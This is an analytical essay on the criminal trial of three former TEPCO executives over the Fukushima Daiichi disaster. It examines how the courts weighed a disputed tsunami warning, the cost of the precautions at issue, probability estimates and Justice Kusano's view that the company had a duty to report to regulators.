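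Prosecutors who charged a manager with failing to study the curves would also have to show that a study would have prevented the crash. Kunieda's formula would have identified the problem, since at 120 km/h it gives a figure for this curve about a third higher than the level at which a car begins to roll over. But JR West's own estimate, announced on the day of the crash, put the overturning speed at 133 km/h. Its engineers had used the centre of gravity of an empty train and ignored the swaying of the cars and the give in their springs. A manager who received that estimate in 1996 would have concluded that a train at the 120 km/h limit could take the curve without braking and stay upright.

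## The TEPCO trial: when a disputed scientific warning counts

TEPCO's nuclear managers had a calculation that gave a tsunami more than five metres higher than the ground under the main buildings of reactors 1 to 4. The courts still acquitted the defendants, mainly because the figure depended on a view about earthquakes that specialists disputed. The judgment of the Tokyo High Court (2023) gives the fullest account of the reasoning and includes a summary of the findings of the first trial in 2019.

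### How a contractor arrived at 15.7 metres

In 2002 two groups of specialists published conflicting views of the Japan Trench, off north-eastern Japan. In February a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers issued a method for calculating the highest tsunami a nuclear plant should be able to withstand. Engineers start with past tsunamis that left reliable traces on the coast and model a fault that would reproduce the height of those traces. They then vary the fault's depth, direction and angle within reasonable limits, run many simulations, and use the one that produces the highest water at the plant. The subcommittee marked out areas of the trench for such faults off Sanriku in the north and Boso in the south. It marked none off Fukushima and Ibaraki, because no earthquake there had caused a tsunami in the past 400 years and so there were no traces to model. The method gave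 a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi.

The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body under the education and science ministry, published the Long-Term Evaluation on 31 July. Its committees of leading specialists had prepared it. The part that mattered for Fukushima concerned tsunami earthquakes, which happen close to the trench and raise large waves without strong shaking. The headquarters counted three in 400 years, in 1611 and 1896 off Sanriku and in 1677 off Boso. It treated the whole strip beside the trench, about 800 kilometres long and 70 wide, as a single area. It judged that an earthquake like the one in 1896, with a magnitude of about 8.2, could happen anywhere in that area, and estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20%.

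The 20% that appears in most accounts of the case was for the whole trench. Three earthquakes in 400 years is about one every 133 years. If they come at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), which is about 20%. But each earthquake breaks only about 200 kilometres of the strip, so the headquarters put the average interval for any particular stretch of that length at about 530 years. On the same assumption, the chance of one off Fukushima within 30 years was between 5 and 6%.

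The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), the regulator at the time, asked TEPCO about the Evaluation within weeks. TEPCO's civil engineering group answered that the plant was safe by the February method, that there was no historical record of a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima, and that the plate boundary was different there. It proposed to take account of the Evaluation later, in a study of probabilities. One of the engineers emailed a seismologist who had sat on the subcommittee for trench earthquakes to ask what the Evaluation was based on. The seismologist replied only that opinions had been divided and that the committee had concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere.

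In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission revised its guidelines to require that plants withstand even an extremely rare tsunami, if it was reasonable to suppose that one might come during the plant's lifetime. NISA told operators to check their existing plants against the new guidelines. For this check, TEPCO's civil engineers asked an affiliated company in January 2008 to work out what the Evaluation would mean for Fukushima Daiichi.

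The contractor took the fault model for the 1896 earthquake from the February method, moved it into the part of the trench that the method had left blank, and varied the conditions in the usual way. In March it reported a maximum water height of 15.707 metres, at the southern end of the site. In April it added that the water would rise to 19.933 metres against a vertical wall around the site if TEPCO built one.

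### What the three executives learned

Muto was the first of the defendants to hear of this, on 10 June 2008, when he was deputy head of the nuclear division. The engineers gave him both figures and asked whether to use the Evaluation in the safety check. They told him that the Evaluation was unreliable, because it gave no clear grounds for drawing the area as it did, but that TEPCO would have to use it because specialists involved in reviewing the check wanted it included. They also reported a survey in which seismologists had given an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it could not happen off Fukushima. Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities and told them to look into possible defences.

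At a second meeting, on 31 July, he heard that an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen and take at least four years. He decided that TEPCO would complete the safety check with the February method and commission the Society of Civil Engineers to study how to treat tsunami earthquakes on the Pacific side. TEPCO would then build whatever the study showed was necessary. He told the staff to explain this plan to outside experts and get their views. Some had comments, but in the end nobody objected.

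Takekuro, who headed the division, heard about the high figure and the plan from Muto in early August and did not object either. In April or May 2009 another manager gave him the 15.7-metre figure and several reasons to doubt the Evaluation, and told him the study would take years.

Katsumata knew the least. At a meeting in February 2009, when he was chairman, he heard the same manager say that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody explained to him what this was based on, and the courts found no evidence that anyone had told him about the Evaluation or the 15.7 metres.

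The appointed attorneys tried to show that all three had known earlier. A former head of TEPCO's earthquake response centre told prosecutors that a management meeting on 16 February 2008 had approved using the Evaluation in the safety check. Yuichi Kaido, a lawyer for the victims, made the same claim in a January 2019 paper on the trial. If they were right, Muto overturned a settled policy that July, which would look much worse than deciding an open question. The meeting's handout proposed raising the assumed tsunami to "7.7 metres or more", but the notes of the discussion covered only ground shaking, and the contractor had barely started its calculation. In May a TEPCO engineer was still telling other power companies that TEPCO had not decided. The courts found no proof that the meeting had adopted the policy.

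### Four questions to ask of a contested warning

The legal issue was whether this information would have made the people running the plant recognise a realistic possibility of a tsunami above the 10-metre ground. The High Court accepted that the Evaluation had a weight nobody could overlook and that a nuclear operator should examine such a view carefully. It was still not satisfied that the Evaluation showed a realistic possibility, and the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) found nothing unreasonable in that conclusion. Neither court set out a formal test, but their reasons come down to four questions:

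1. Did the authors of the warning give positive grounds for expecting the danger at this place, or did they only decline to rule it out?
2. How much confidence did the authors themselves have in it?
3. How widely did other specialists accept it?
4. Had regulators, local authorities and other operators acted on it?

The Evaluation gave little explanation of its grounds. The headquarters had written that there were too few past examples to conclude that these earthquakes were unique to Sanriku. It therefore assumed that they could happen wherever the plate boundary had the same structure, and said it could not specify where. The High Court took this to mean that the headquarters had included stretches of the trench where an earthquake merely could not be ruled out. Two members of the headquarters' committees testified that they had also had in mind a 1980 paper by Fukao and Kanjo, who found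 that low-frequency earthquakes were concentrated near the trench. This finding might have given positive support for the assumption, but the Evaluation did not cite the paper.

The attorneys answered that three historical tsunamis and a continuous plate boundary were grounds enough. The lack of any record of such an earthquake off Fukushima is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If the headquarters was right and each stretch of the boundary had one about every 530 years, any particular stretch would still have a 47% chance of going 400 years without one. This calculation is not itself evidence that the stretch off Fukushima was dangerous.

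In *Reflections on the TEPCO Trial*, Johnson, Fukurai and Hirayama (2020) make a much stronger claim than the attorneys needed to, calling the 2011 earthquake a high-probability event because huge earthquakes and tsunamis had struck the north-eastern coast in 869, 1611, 1793, 1896 and 1933. But the coast is long, and the experts disagreed about whether what had happened off Sanriku could happen off Fukushima. The 869 earthquake was closer to Fukushima, and research on it was advancing quickly. When TEPCO had a tsunami of that type simulated in late 2008, the water reached about 9 metres, not quite high enough to reach the main site.

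The confidence rating seems at first to be the defence's strongest point. In March 2003 the headquarters graded its confidence in its forecasts from A to D. For tsunami earthquakes along the trench, it gave the magnitude an A, but gave both the area and the probability a C, meaning "somewhat low". The High Court thought the two Cs implied rather low confidence overall. The attorneys said the C for the area meant only that nobody could tell where in the strip the next earthquake would come. They were largely right about the wording, since the published definition of the grade states that an earthquake is expected somewhere in the area. But someone responsible for a single plant needed to know about one part of the strip, and the headquarters could tell them little about that part.

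Several other specialists had published papers arguing that the northern and southern parts of the trench differ. The north has a wedge of sediment at the plate boundary, which many seismologists connected with tsunami earthquakes. One expert witness called it crude to lump such different stretches together, and supposed that the headquarters had had no other way to assess Fukushima. The 1611 earthquake was also doubtful, because a seismologist who had helped to prepare the Evaluation had repeatedly changed his mind about what type it was. Without it, the headquarters would have had two examples instead of three.

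Surveys of experts, however, gave substantial weight to the view that a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima. In 2004 the Society of Civil Engineers' tsunami subcommittee asked members and others to divide a total weight of 1 between the two views. The five seismologists gave an average of 0.62 to an earthquake anywhere along the trench, although the average for everyone who answered was 0.41. In a 2009 survey, eleven specialists divided the weight among three options: 0.35 to earthquakes only off Sanriku and Boso, 0.32 to earthquakes anywhere but with less slip on the fault in the south, and 0.33 to earthquakes like that of 1896 anywhere. The last two options, which together received nearly two-thirds of the weight, both allowed for a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima.

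The High Court gave little weight to these averages. The answers were scattered, the respondents had not all understood the question in the same way, and the subcommittee had not followed the careful procedure American researchers had developed for collecting expert judgments. These are fair reasons not to treat 0.62 as a measurement. But when experts split so evenly, neither side is a fringe, and the judges in effect wanted something closer to general acceptance. That standard is hard for any warning about a rare event to meet, because specialists rarely have enough cases to settle their disagreements.

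The official response was clearer, and it favoured the defendants. In January 2006 the government's Central Disaster Management Council left earthquakes off Fukushima and Ibaraki out of its planning, and the two prefectures did not use the Evaluation in their tsunami maps. NISA filed the Evaluation's 2009 revision as "reference information", the lowest of three classes. Tohoku Electric did not use the Evaluation for its plant at Onagawa, and the government's nuclear safety organisation accepted the company's report. Japan Atomic Power improved the defences of its Tokai No. 2 plant. In slides for a public meeting in January 2019, Kaido presented this as a response to the Evaluation, as did the appointed attorneys, but the district court said the company had assumed different earthquakes for the north and the south. No operator shut down a reactor because of the Evaluation.

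### What kind of number 15.7 metres was

The High Court also objected to the 2008 tsunami calculation. The Society's method allows for uncertainty by taking the worst of many simulated cases, but it starts with an earthquake whose location is well supported by the historical record. The contractor started with an earthquake that might never happen off Fukushima, then took the worst of the simulated cases. The judges thought this added a different kind of uncertainty, which the method was not designed to handle. They also thought it hard to expect a nuclear operator to combine two documents with opposite conclusions about the same stretch of trench.

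The objection has some force, because 15.707 metres was a worst case, not a forecast. The water might reach that height if an earthquake like that of 1896 happened off Fukushima and the fault lay in the worst position for the plant. Still, engineers routinely design for such cases, and the 2006 guidelines asked operators to consider extremely rare tsunamis. A manager could reasonably think the event unlikely and still see that the plant had no defence against it.

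TEPCO also had an estimate of the chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at reactors 1 to 4. The same contractor calculated it in December 2004, giving the two views of the trench equal weight, and arrived at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year. An expert panel of the Nuclear Safety Commission later proposed limits of about 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor core and 1 in 100,000 for failure of the containment around it. The appointed attorneys said a figure so close to the stricter limit required action. The High Court said the figure was broadly within the acceptable range.

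Oddly, the judges relied on this figure just after saying that the method behind it had many shortcomings. If the method was too immature to show that the plant was in danger, it could hardly show that the plant was safe. The contractor's next estimate, for reactor 4, was roughly ten times higher, at slightly less than 1 in 10,000. But the contractor delivered the report containing that estimate on 28 March 2011, seventeen days after the tsunami, and the court found no proof that even TEPCO's engineers had seen the preliminary figures before the disaster.

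### Whether science can settle the matter

The attorneys argued on appeal that courts should judge a warning's reliability on scientific grounds alone. If social attitudes did count, they said, the judges should start from the public's plain wish for nuclear plants to be absolutely safe. The attorneys also argued that the Evaluation was the state's unified view, so a court should treat it as reliable unless something specific cast doubt on it. If the court had accepted these arguments together, an operator would have had to act on the most cautious credible view, even while other experts disagreed.

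The district court had looked for society's standard in the regulations and official guidelines of the time. It concluded that they required protection against natural disasters that were reasonably predictable with the latest knowledge, but not a guarantee that radioactive material would never escape. Judge Kenichi Nagafuchi said that nobody could run a nuclear plant if the law made operators foresee and guard against every conceivable tsunami, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. His argument addresses a broader demand than the attorneys made, since they wanted TEPCO to act on one published assessment by a government body.

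The High Court gave a better reply, saying that science cannot determine whether a judgment that an event "cannot be ruled out" is enough to impose a duty backed by criminal punishment. Maeda agrees, and adds that natural science cannot determine how probable an accident must be before someone has to prevent it. The answer also depends on how the precaution would affect other people, which here included the effects of cutting the electricity supply. He also says that the apprehension theory is plainly wrong if it means that a plant must stop whenever any expert points to some danger. In his comment on the Supreme Court's decision, Maeda says that the attorneys' appeal to the public's wish for absolute safety would leave no room for the compromise between people's views that is necessary in law.

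The burden of proof counted against the attorneys too. In December 2008 a senior seismologist told TEPCO's engineers that they would need positive evidence if they were not going to act on the Evaluation. He suggested checking the Fukushima coast for old tsunami deposits, to show that no such tsunami had struck before. This is good advice for someone responsible for a nuclear plant, but a criminal court cannot adopt it as a rule, as the High Court noted, because defendants would then have to prove that the warning was wrong.

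So the courts were right that the final judgment is normative. But it depends partly on how likely a large tsunami was, given the evidence at the time, and seismologists' opinions are better evidence of that than the conduct of government offices. The courts used both, so their answer to the fourth question is the least secure of the four.

### Regulators' inaction as evidence

NISA's handling of the Evaluation is weak evidence about the danger if NISA was relying on TEPCO. The attorneys claimed that TEPCO knew far more about the plant than anyone else and that NISA had accepted its judgment uncritically. NISA also did not yet have the 15.7-metre figure when it decided to treat the 2009 revision as mere reference information. TEPCO reported that figure only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, so we can't infer from NISA's inaction what it would have done with the calculation.

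The High Court dismissed the criticism of NISA and the other bodies as reasoning backwards from the disaster. That isn't a full answer, because what NISA had in its files in 2009 is a fact about 2009. Johnson and colleagues also list weak regulation among the causes of the disaster, and report that TEPCO made false reports during government inspections more than 200 times in the years before it. A company with that record has a poor claim to be reassured by its inspectors. (It is another matter whether the three defendants had any part in the false reports, and the charge did not concern them.)

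The decisions of the disaster council and the prefectures to leave the Evaluation out seem to be stronger evidence for the defence, since these bodies did not depend on TEPCO in the same way. But the council's reasons do not apply well to a nuclear plant. It planned for earthquakes known to recur, and left out those without a confirmed repeat because it considered them unlikely in the near future. That is sensible when a government has to choose which towns to prepare first. The nuclear guidelines revised later that year dealt with extremely rare events during a plant's lifetime, so TEPCO could still have to consider an earthquake that the council had left out. The attorneys argued that these bodies were concerned with general disaster prevention, but the High Court answered that the evidence did not show they had left the Evaluation out for that reason.

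The official response is more useful as evidence about the defendants' state of mind. Takekuro was told in 2009 that the disaster council had not adopted the Evaluation, and no regulator, rival company or outside expert had told any of the three defendants that the plant should close until TEPCO had built defences. Someone in that position could honestly believe that the danger was not yet real enough to act on. The High Court used the same facts to decide both whether the defendants held that belief and whether it was sound, which are separate questions.

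### Seeking an answer or putting one off

Kaido calls the referral to the Society of Civil Engineers a way of buying time. The High Court said that Muto's decision could not possibly be called unreasonable, given the state of the Evaluation and the problems with the calculation. Both descriptions fit some of the facts. Muto had questioned his staff about the grounds for the Evaluation, promised to build whatever the study called for, and had the plan put to outside experts. TEPCO also looked for tsunami deposits on the coast between December 2009 and March 2010. In 2009, when Muto came across a note about the earthquake of 869, he asked an engineer about it and was told that the Society would study that too.

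On the other hand, the study was expected to take about three years, and a breakwater would have needed at least four more. The attorneys complained that TEPCO began none of the defensive works in the meantime, even the easy ones. The court answered that nobody had proved the works would have prevented the accident, a point that belongs to the argument about precautions. No evidence showed that anyone had kept Muto informed of the study's progress. TEPCO also sent the question to the organisation whose subcommittee had left Fukushima blank. In June 2008, the engineers had warned Muto that TEPCO would have to explain in public why its defences were unfinished when the safety check ended, then due in June 2009. Completing the check with the old method let TEPCO avoid that explanation, at least for a while.

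Inquiry differs from postponement mostly in what people do while they wait. An executive who really wants an answer will usually set a deadline, check on progress, and consider inexpensive precautions in case the answer is bad. The High Court did not examine the referral in this way. It asked whether Muto had good reason to doubt the warning, and once it found that he had, it saw no need for him to gather or order more information.

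Under this approach, an executive who refers a warning to experts can cite their unfinished work as proof that the warning was unsettled. The district court counted it in the defendants' favour that they knew the Society was still studying the question, but the Society was studying it because Muto had asked it to. A court could guard against this problem by asking whether the referral was a reasonable way to reach an answer in time, given how serious the danger would be if the warning were right.

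The attorneys argued that the answer was already available. By 7 December 2010, they said, the Society's subcommittee had in effect agreed to assume an earthquake off Fukushima modelled on the one in 1677. TEPCO's contractor had used such a model in August 2008 and calculated a tsunami height of 13.552 metres, well above the site. The attorneys said that if the defendants had asked about the study's progress, they would have learned that the high figure had support. The High Court replied that the contractor had simplified a model in which some parts of the fault slip more than others, and that on 2 March 2011 the subcommittee had still not decided how to calculate tsunamis from such models. It concluded that further inquiry would not have shown the defendants a realistic possibility of such a tsunami before it came.

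If that finding is right, the three would probably have been acquitted even under Matsumiya's stricter approach, which depends on what proper inquiries would have revealed. But it would be an odd vindication, because by then the experts were discussing which earthquake to assume off Fukushima, where they had assumed none nine years earlier.

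## Shutting down or reporting: how the precaution sets the foreseeability required

A warning can justify one response but be too weak to justify another. If an engineer reports that a valve may be faulty, the manager should have it inspected, but he would probably want to know more before closing the factory. The judges in the TEPCO case therefore had to settle what the defendants were supposed to do about the tsunami warning before deciding whether it was strong enough to require that response.

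According to the summary in the Tokyo High Court's judgment, the trial judges found it hard to say that the defendants had no possibility at all of foreseeing a tsunami above the 10-metre ground, since all three knew that some people thought one possible. The judges acquitted them because the grounds for expecting such a tsunami were not reliable and specific enough to justify a legal duty, enforced by punishment, to take the precaution at issue.

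The High Court approved of this test. It reasoned that a duty to avoid harm requires a person to take a specific step, so a court must judge foreseeability in relation to that step too. Maeda calls this a thoroughly ordinary point, and says that courts have applied it more consciously since the Supreme Court's JR West decision of 2017. The charge in JR West concerned equipment at one curve, so the courts wanted evidence of danger at that curve. In the TEPCO case the precaution was drastic, so they wanted stronger grounds for believing that the tsunami would come. The prosecution's choice of precaution was therefore very important, because the same evidence might have been enough for a milder one.

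### Why only a shutdown was left

The appointed attorneys said that TEPCO should have kept the water off the site, for example with a sea wall, and out of the buildings if it got that far. They said it should also have fitted watertight doors to the rooms with vital equipment and stored spare cooling equipment on high ground, and should have shut the plant down until it had all of these defences.

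They did not claim that TEPCO could have finished the works by 11 March 2011 if it had begun when each defendant learned of the danger. The breakwater that Muto's staff described in July 2008 would have taken until at least the summer of 2012. The trial court therefore treated a shutdown by early March 2011 as the only precaution it had to consider. In their closing argument, however, the attorneys said that the works would have prevented the accident, citing an expert's testimony that this was not physically impossible. The High Court rejected this as hindsight, because nobody had shown how TEPCO could have known before the earthquake what to build.

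The lawyers for those who filed the criminal complaint thought the works could have gone much faster. In a petition to prosecutors, *上申書－結果回避可能性について－*, Kawai, Yasuda and Kaido (2013) pointed to the Hamaoka nuclear plant in central Japan. After the Fukushima disaster, its owner took about a year to build a wall 1.6 kilometres long, with its top 22 metres above sea level. TEPCO had almost three years between the calculation and the tsunami, so time alone may not have ruled out a wall.

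But a wall built to the 2008 calculation would probably have been in the wrong place. In the calculation, the water came onto the site mainly from the south, so TEPCO would have needed walls along the southern side reaching 17.5 to 22 metres above the reference level, and none in front of reactors 1 to 4. The real tsunami came over the front of the site from the east. TEPCO's engineers later calculated that stopping it would also have required a wall in front of the reactors, and a wall of about 24 metres on part of the southern side where 17.5 had seemed enough.

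Watertight doors had a similar problem, because nobody proved that doors designed for the calculated tsunami would have held against the real one. Engineers design a door to withstand a certain pressure. At an undefended plant, the calculated tsunami would have put about a metre of water around the turbine buildings of reactors 1 to 3. In a simulation of the real tsunami, the water there was four or five metres deep or more, even with the southern walls in place. The 2011 earthquake broke six areas of the plate boundary at once, a possibility the Long-Term Evaluation did not cover. The High Court said that the law cannot oblige a person to prevent a greater danger than he could foresee.

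TEPCO was considering one of the cheaper precautions before it had the 15.7-metre figure. In October 2006 the regulator, NISA, told all operators to consider what would happen to their emergency seawater pumps in a tsunami higher than the design allowed for. The following April TEPCO said it was looking into making the pump motors watertight. After an earthquake shut down another of its nuclear plants, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, in July 2007, TEPCO moved its staff to strengthening equipment against shaking. Its earlier interest in watertight motors shows that a company could see some reason for them without believing that a particular tsunami was coming.

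The complainants' lawyers listed other modest steps. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 kept working after the tsunami, and they argued that a cable from there could have powered the cooling of reactor 1. TEPCO had considered such a link in 2006, which the lawyers said would have cost billions of yen, and it laid a cable within seven weeks of the disaster. Such a precaution seems to need little foresight to justify it. But the lawyers also said the water soaked the switchgear that distributes power around the plant, so electricity from reactor 6 might not have reached the pumps.

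On appeal, the attorneys returned to the easier works and said that TEPCO could have begun with them. The High Court answered that the attorneys had not said which part of the damage each measure would have prevented. A cheap precaution against a very large accident can be justified by a lower degree of foreseeability, but when someone is prosecuted for omitting it, it is harder to prove that the precaution would have worked.

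### Why an early shutdown would have worked

An earlier shutdown avoids that difficulty, even though the three running reactors stopped automatically when the ground shook. Used fuel gives off far more heat in the first hours after a reactor stops than it does a year later. By the complainants' estimate, reactor 1 was still producing 3 to 4% of its full heat a minute after it stopped. If it had stopped a year earlier, it would have been producing about 0.04%, and less than a tonne of water an hour would have cooled it. The three reactors that had been running were the ones that melted down, while reactors 4 to 6 were already shut for inspection on the day of the earthquake.

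The attorneys had said that, to be sure of preventing the accident, TEPCO would also have had to keep the reactor vessels full of water. The trial court thought this idea came from knowledge gained after the disaster and would have been quite difficult to carry out at the time. But it did not acquit on this ground, and most of its reasoning about a shutdown concerned whether the defendants were obliged to order one.

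The High Court also objected that the planned works would not have stopped the 2011 tsunami, so the attorneys were in effect asking TEPCO to close the plant while it built something useless. If TEPCO had finished quickly, it would have restarted the reactors behind walls in the wrong place, so the attorneys' case depended on the works being unfinished when the tsunami came. This objection makes the reason for closing the plant look weaker, but it doesn't show that a closure would have failed, because a plant still shut on 11 March would have been much safer whatever the state of the works.

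The attorneys also challenged the idea that requiring a shutdown took more foreseeability than requiring the protective works. They argued that running the plant without proper defences was a danger the law did not permit, so defendants who could foresee enough to be obliged to build the defences were also obliged to stop the reactors until the defences were ready. Similarly, people usually think that a driver who has reason to repair his brakes should not drive until he has done so.

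The High Court's reply was mostly procedural. The attorneys had themselves made the shutdown the main issue before the trial, and they had not proved that the works would have prevented the accident. A better reply would have been that a sea wall protects a plant for decades, while a shutdown during its construction avoids only the danger of those few years. A manager could reasonably think a tsunami was likely enough in the next forty years to justify a wall, but too unlikely in the next four to justify doing without the electricity. The comparison with a car fails here, because bad brakes are dangerous on every journey.

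### What made a shutdown so demanding

No accident had happened and no authority had ordered a stop. The trial court found that TEPCO would therefore have had to explain a long closure to its own staff, local governments, government agencies and another power company, and get them to agree, which required specific grounds.

The High Court gave more weight to the electricity supply. It described a shutdown as a "heavy choice" for a nuclear operator that required a correspondingly high degree of foreseeability. TEPCO had a legal duty to supply power, and the judges thought losing the plant could make the supply less secure for some years, possibly endangering lives and damaging the economy. In their view, a company in that position could not close a plant for vague reasons. They added that the safety check under the 2006 guidelines was voluntary and did not cancel the plant's existing permission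 to operate.

The harm from a shutdown would have fallen on the public, and a hospital without power is a much better reason for caution about a shutdown than a fall in TEPCO's profits. Maeda cites Takuto Yasuda's view that a court could not possibly limit the precautions at a nuclear plant to those that leave it profitable for a private company, but the High Court did not limit them in that way.

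Still, the judges said little about what a shutdown would actually have done. They said the plant supplied "a certain share" of TEPCO's electricity, but didn't give the share or estimate the likely shortage. The attorneys complained of this on appeal, and argued that a shutdown would have raised no procedural or technical problem once TEPCO decided it was necessary. The High Court did not answer the point directly, because it had already concluded that the defendants could not have foreseen the tsunami well enough.

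Experience at other plants suggests that a shutdown was possible. The complainants' lawyers noted that the 2007 earthquake stopped all of Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where the first reactor returned to commercial operation only in December 2009. TEPCO's customers evidently managed without that plant, though its outage may have made TEPCO need Fukushima Daiichi more. In December 2008 the owner of Hamaoka decided to permanently close its two oldest reactors because it could not practically strengthen them against earthquakes. But its voluntary decision to retire two old reactors does not show that closing four others would have been easy.

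Justice Koichi Kusano, one of the Supreme Court judges who upheld the acquittals, explained the high standard differently. He said that a shutdown would seriously affect national energy policy and people's lives. In his view, the defendants could order one on their own authority only if a tsunami was probable enough for them to justify the decision to TEPCO's stakeholders. He did not say who the stakeholders were. If he meant mainly investors and customers, the test seems odd in a criminal case about people who died after being taken from hospitals and care homes. If he meant everyone the plant affected, nearby residents might have accepted a shutdown on much weaker grounds than shareholders would.

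### What 20% in thirty years comes to

The headquarters gave a 20% chance of a tsunami earthquake somewhere along the trench within 30 years, but the defendants had much less time to act on the calculation. The contractor delivered the last of its results in April 2008, 35 months before the tsunami. If the chance of such an earthquake is the same every year, p, then the chance of 30 years without one is (1 − p)^30. Setting that equal to 80% gives a p of about 0.74%, which makes the chance over 35 months about 2.1%.

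Those figures are for the whole 800 kilometres of the trench. For a single stretch, the headquarters estimated one earthquake in about 530 years, which works out to about 0.19% a year and 0.55% over the 35 months, or roughly 1 in 180. In the preface to the Evaluation, the headquarters warned that its probabilities contained errors because there were too few records of past earthquakes. The attorneys said it added this warning only because the Cabinet Office had asked for it, for administrative and financial reasons. In its figures for January 2026, the headquarters puts the 30-year chance for the whole trench at about 30% and counts four such earthquakes since 1600, but a court has to judge the defendants on the figures they could have had.

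The 0.19% figure is only the chance of an earthquake, and most such earthquakes might not have flooded the site, since 15.7 metres was the worst of many simulated cases. At the June 2008 meeting, Muto's staff also gave him an estimate of the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at reactor 6, which was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Over 35 months, that is between about 1 in 3,400 and 1 in 34,000.

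Whether a chance of this size is worth acting on depends on what the action costs. A simple way to compare the two is the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost of the precaution ÷ loss avoided

If the disaster is more likely than this, the precaution is worth its cost on average. Maeda reports that TEPCO shareholders claimed 22 trillion yen in a lawsuit, which can serve as a starting figure for the loss. The courts gave no cost for a shutdown, so the costs below are invented, as is the larger loss of 100 trillion yen.

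| Precaution | Cost per year | Loss avoided | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 100 billion yen | 22 trillion yen | 0.45% (1 in 220) |
| More expensive shutdown | 300 billion yen | 22 trillion yen | 1.4% (1 in 73) |
| Shutdown, larger loss | 100 billion yen | 100 trillion yen | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| Modest works | 1 billion yen | 22 trillion yen | 0.0045% (1 in 22,000) |

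With the costs in the first row, the probability for the whole trench, 0.74%, would justify a shutdown, but the probability for one stretch, 0.19%, which is more relevant to a single plant, would not. If the loss were 100 trillion yen, even 0.19% would be enough. But if Muto's estimate for a tsunami above 10 metres was roughly right, none of these shutdowns was worth its cost, because the highest value in the estimated range was 0.01% a year. The modest works would have been worthwhile at that value, though not at the lowest, assuming they were certain to succeed. If they had only an even chance of preventing the disaster, they would avoid half the loss on average, so the break-even probability would double.

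The courts made no calculation of this kind. The High Court did compare the estimated chance of a high tsunami with proposed safety limits for nuclear plants, but those limits are the same whatever the precaution costs. The judges had good reasons to avoid such calculations. There is no agreed price for a death or an abandoned town, and a manager whose guess is slightly on the wrong side of the break-even point has not obviously committed a crime. Criminal courts would at least want the guess to be wrong by a clear margin.

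### Whether gravity counted for enough

The calculations do show how the seriousness of an accident should affect the probability needed to justify a precaution. If the possible loss is ten times as great, a tenth of the probability is enough for the same precaution.

The trial court said it had to take into account the enormous damage a nuclear accident could do, but warned against giving this too much emphasis. Because scientists could not fully explain how tsunamis arise or predict them accurately, too much emphasis would require operators to guard against every conceivable tsunami, a rule the court rejected. On appeal, the attorneys argued that the judges had given too little weight to the damage and too much to the difficulty of a shutdown that TEPCO had never tried to arrange. The High Court answered that the trial judges had recognised how grave the harm was, and that the real question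 was which tsunamis a plant had to be safe against.

That answer is incomplete. Both courts said clearly that the burden of a shutdown raised the degree of foreseeability required, but they did not say how far, if at all, the gravity of a nuclear accident lowered it again. The attorneys' complaint on this point was fair, though a better explanation might have led to the same result.

The trial court's worry was still reasonable. If the possible loss is large enough, multiplying it by almost any probability will seem to justify a shutdown, even if the probability is little better than a guess. A plant might receive several such warnings about different dangers and have to close for each of them. So it makes sense to ask for positive evidence of a danger before multiplying its probability by the loss. The Evaluation was much better than a guess, as the division among experts showed, so the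 judges should have given gravity more weight when deciding how seriously the defendants had to take the Evaluation. But on the estimates TEPCO had for a tsunami above 10 metres, a shutdown would still have been hard to justify. Giving gravity more weight would have helped the prosecution more if it could have charged the defendants with failing to take a cheaper precaution.

### Justice Kusano's alternative charge

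Kusano thought there was such a charge. He agreed with the acquittals, but he added his own opinion on what the defendants should have done, hoping to help prevent another disaster. The prosecution had assumed that TEPCO's executives had to decide on the defences themselves. Kusano pointed out that the law gave the decision to the government as well, and said the defendants' most urgent responsibility was to give the government the information it needed.

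Kusano relied on the Electricity Business Act as it stood before 2012. The economy minister could order an operator to repair or alter a plant that did not meet the technical standards, or to stop using it temporarily. The Act also required each reactor to stop for an inspection at least every 13 months. Inspectors had to confirm that the reactor met the standards, so Kusano reasoned that it could not restart until the operator had carried out any order, and that no executive would have had to decide to close the plant.

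In his view, TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 tsunami calculation promptly. He based this on the weight of the Evaluation, on NISA's instruction to report the results of the safety check, and on the damage that a 15.7-metre tsunami could do to the site. TEPCO had the figure in about April 2008 but did not report it until four days before the 2011 tsunami, more than two years and ten months later.

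If TEPCO had reported promptly, Kusano argued, the government could have ordered it without delay to protect the plant against the calculated tsunami. Within 13 months of the order, every reactor on the 10-metre ground would have reached its next inspection and stopped. TEPCO could not have finished the protective works by March 2011, so the reactors would still have been out of use when the tsunami came, and the deaths and injuries might not have happened. On his timetable, even an order in early February 2010, some 22 months after the calculation, would have stopped them all before the tsunami, although a reactor stopped only a few weeks earlier would still have needed much more cooling than one idle for a year.

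This charge would have suited the principle that both lower courts applied. Sending a calculation to a regulator costs almost nothing and does not cut off anyone's electricity, so it should require much less foresight than shutting down a plant. Yamazaki was acquitted even though the precaution in his case was cheap, because nobody had told him that the curve at Amagasaki was dangerous. TEPCO, however, had a figure for its own plant. Kusano described it as the result of applying the engineers' method correctly to the Evaluation, whereas the High Court had objected to combining the two. He could accept the figure and still agree to the acquittal, because information can be important enough to report before it shows that a disaster is a realistic possibility.

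The weak point is the government's response. Kusano himself wrote that a court would need to examine carefully whether the government would really have issued the order without delay. NISA had treated the 2009 revision of the Evaluation as mere reference information, and the NISA official examining TEPCO's safety check did not think that it should use the Evaluation at all. Before issuing an order, the minister would have had to find that the plant fell short of the standards, so the argument about earthquakes off Fukushima would have started again inside the ministry.

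Kusano said the answer also depends on whether the government should have issued the order. The prosecution's task is easier if a court may assume that officials would have done their duty. If the court must instead ask what those particular officials would probably have done, there is plenty of room for reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court had faced a related question in 2022, when it ruled on the state's liability for the accident.

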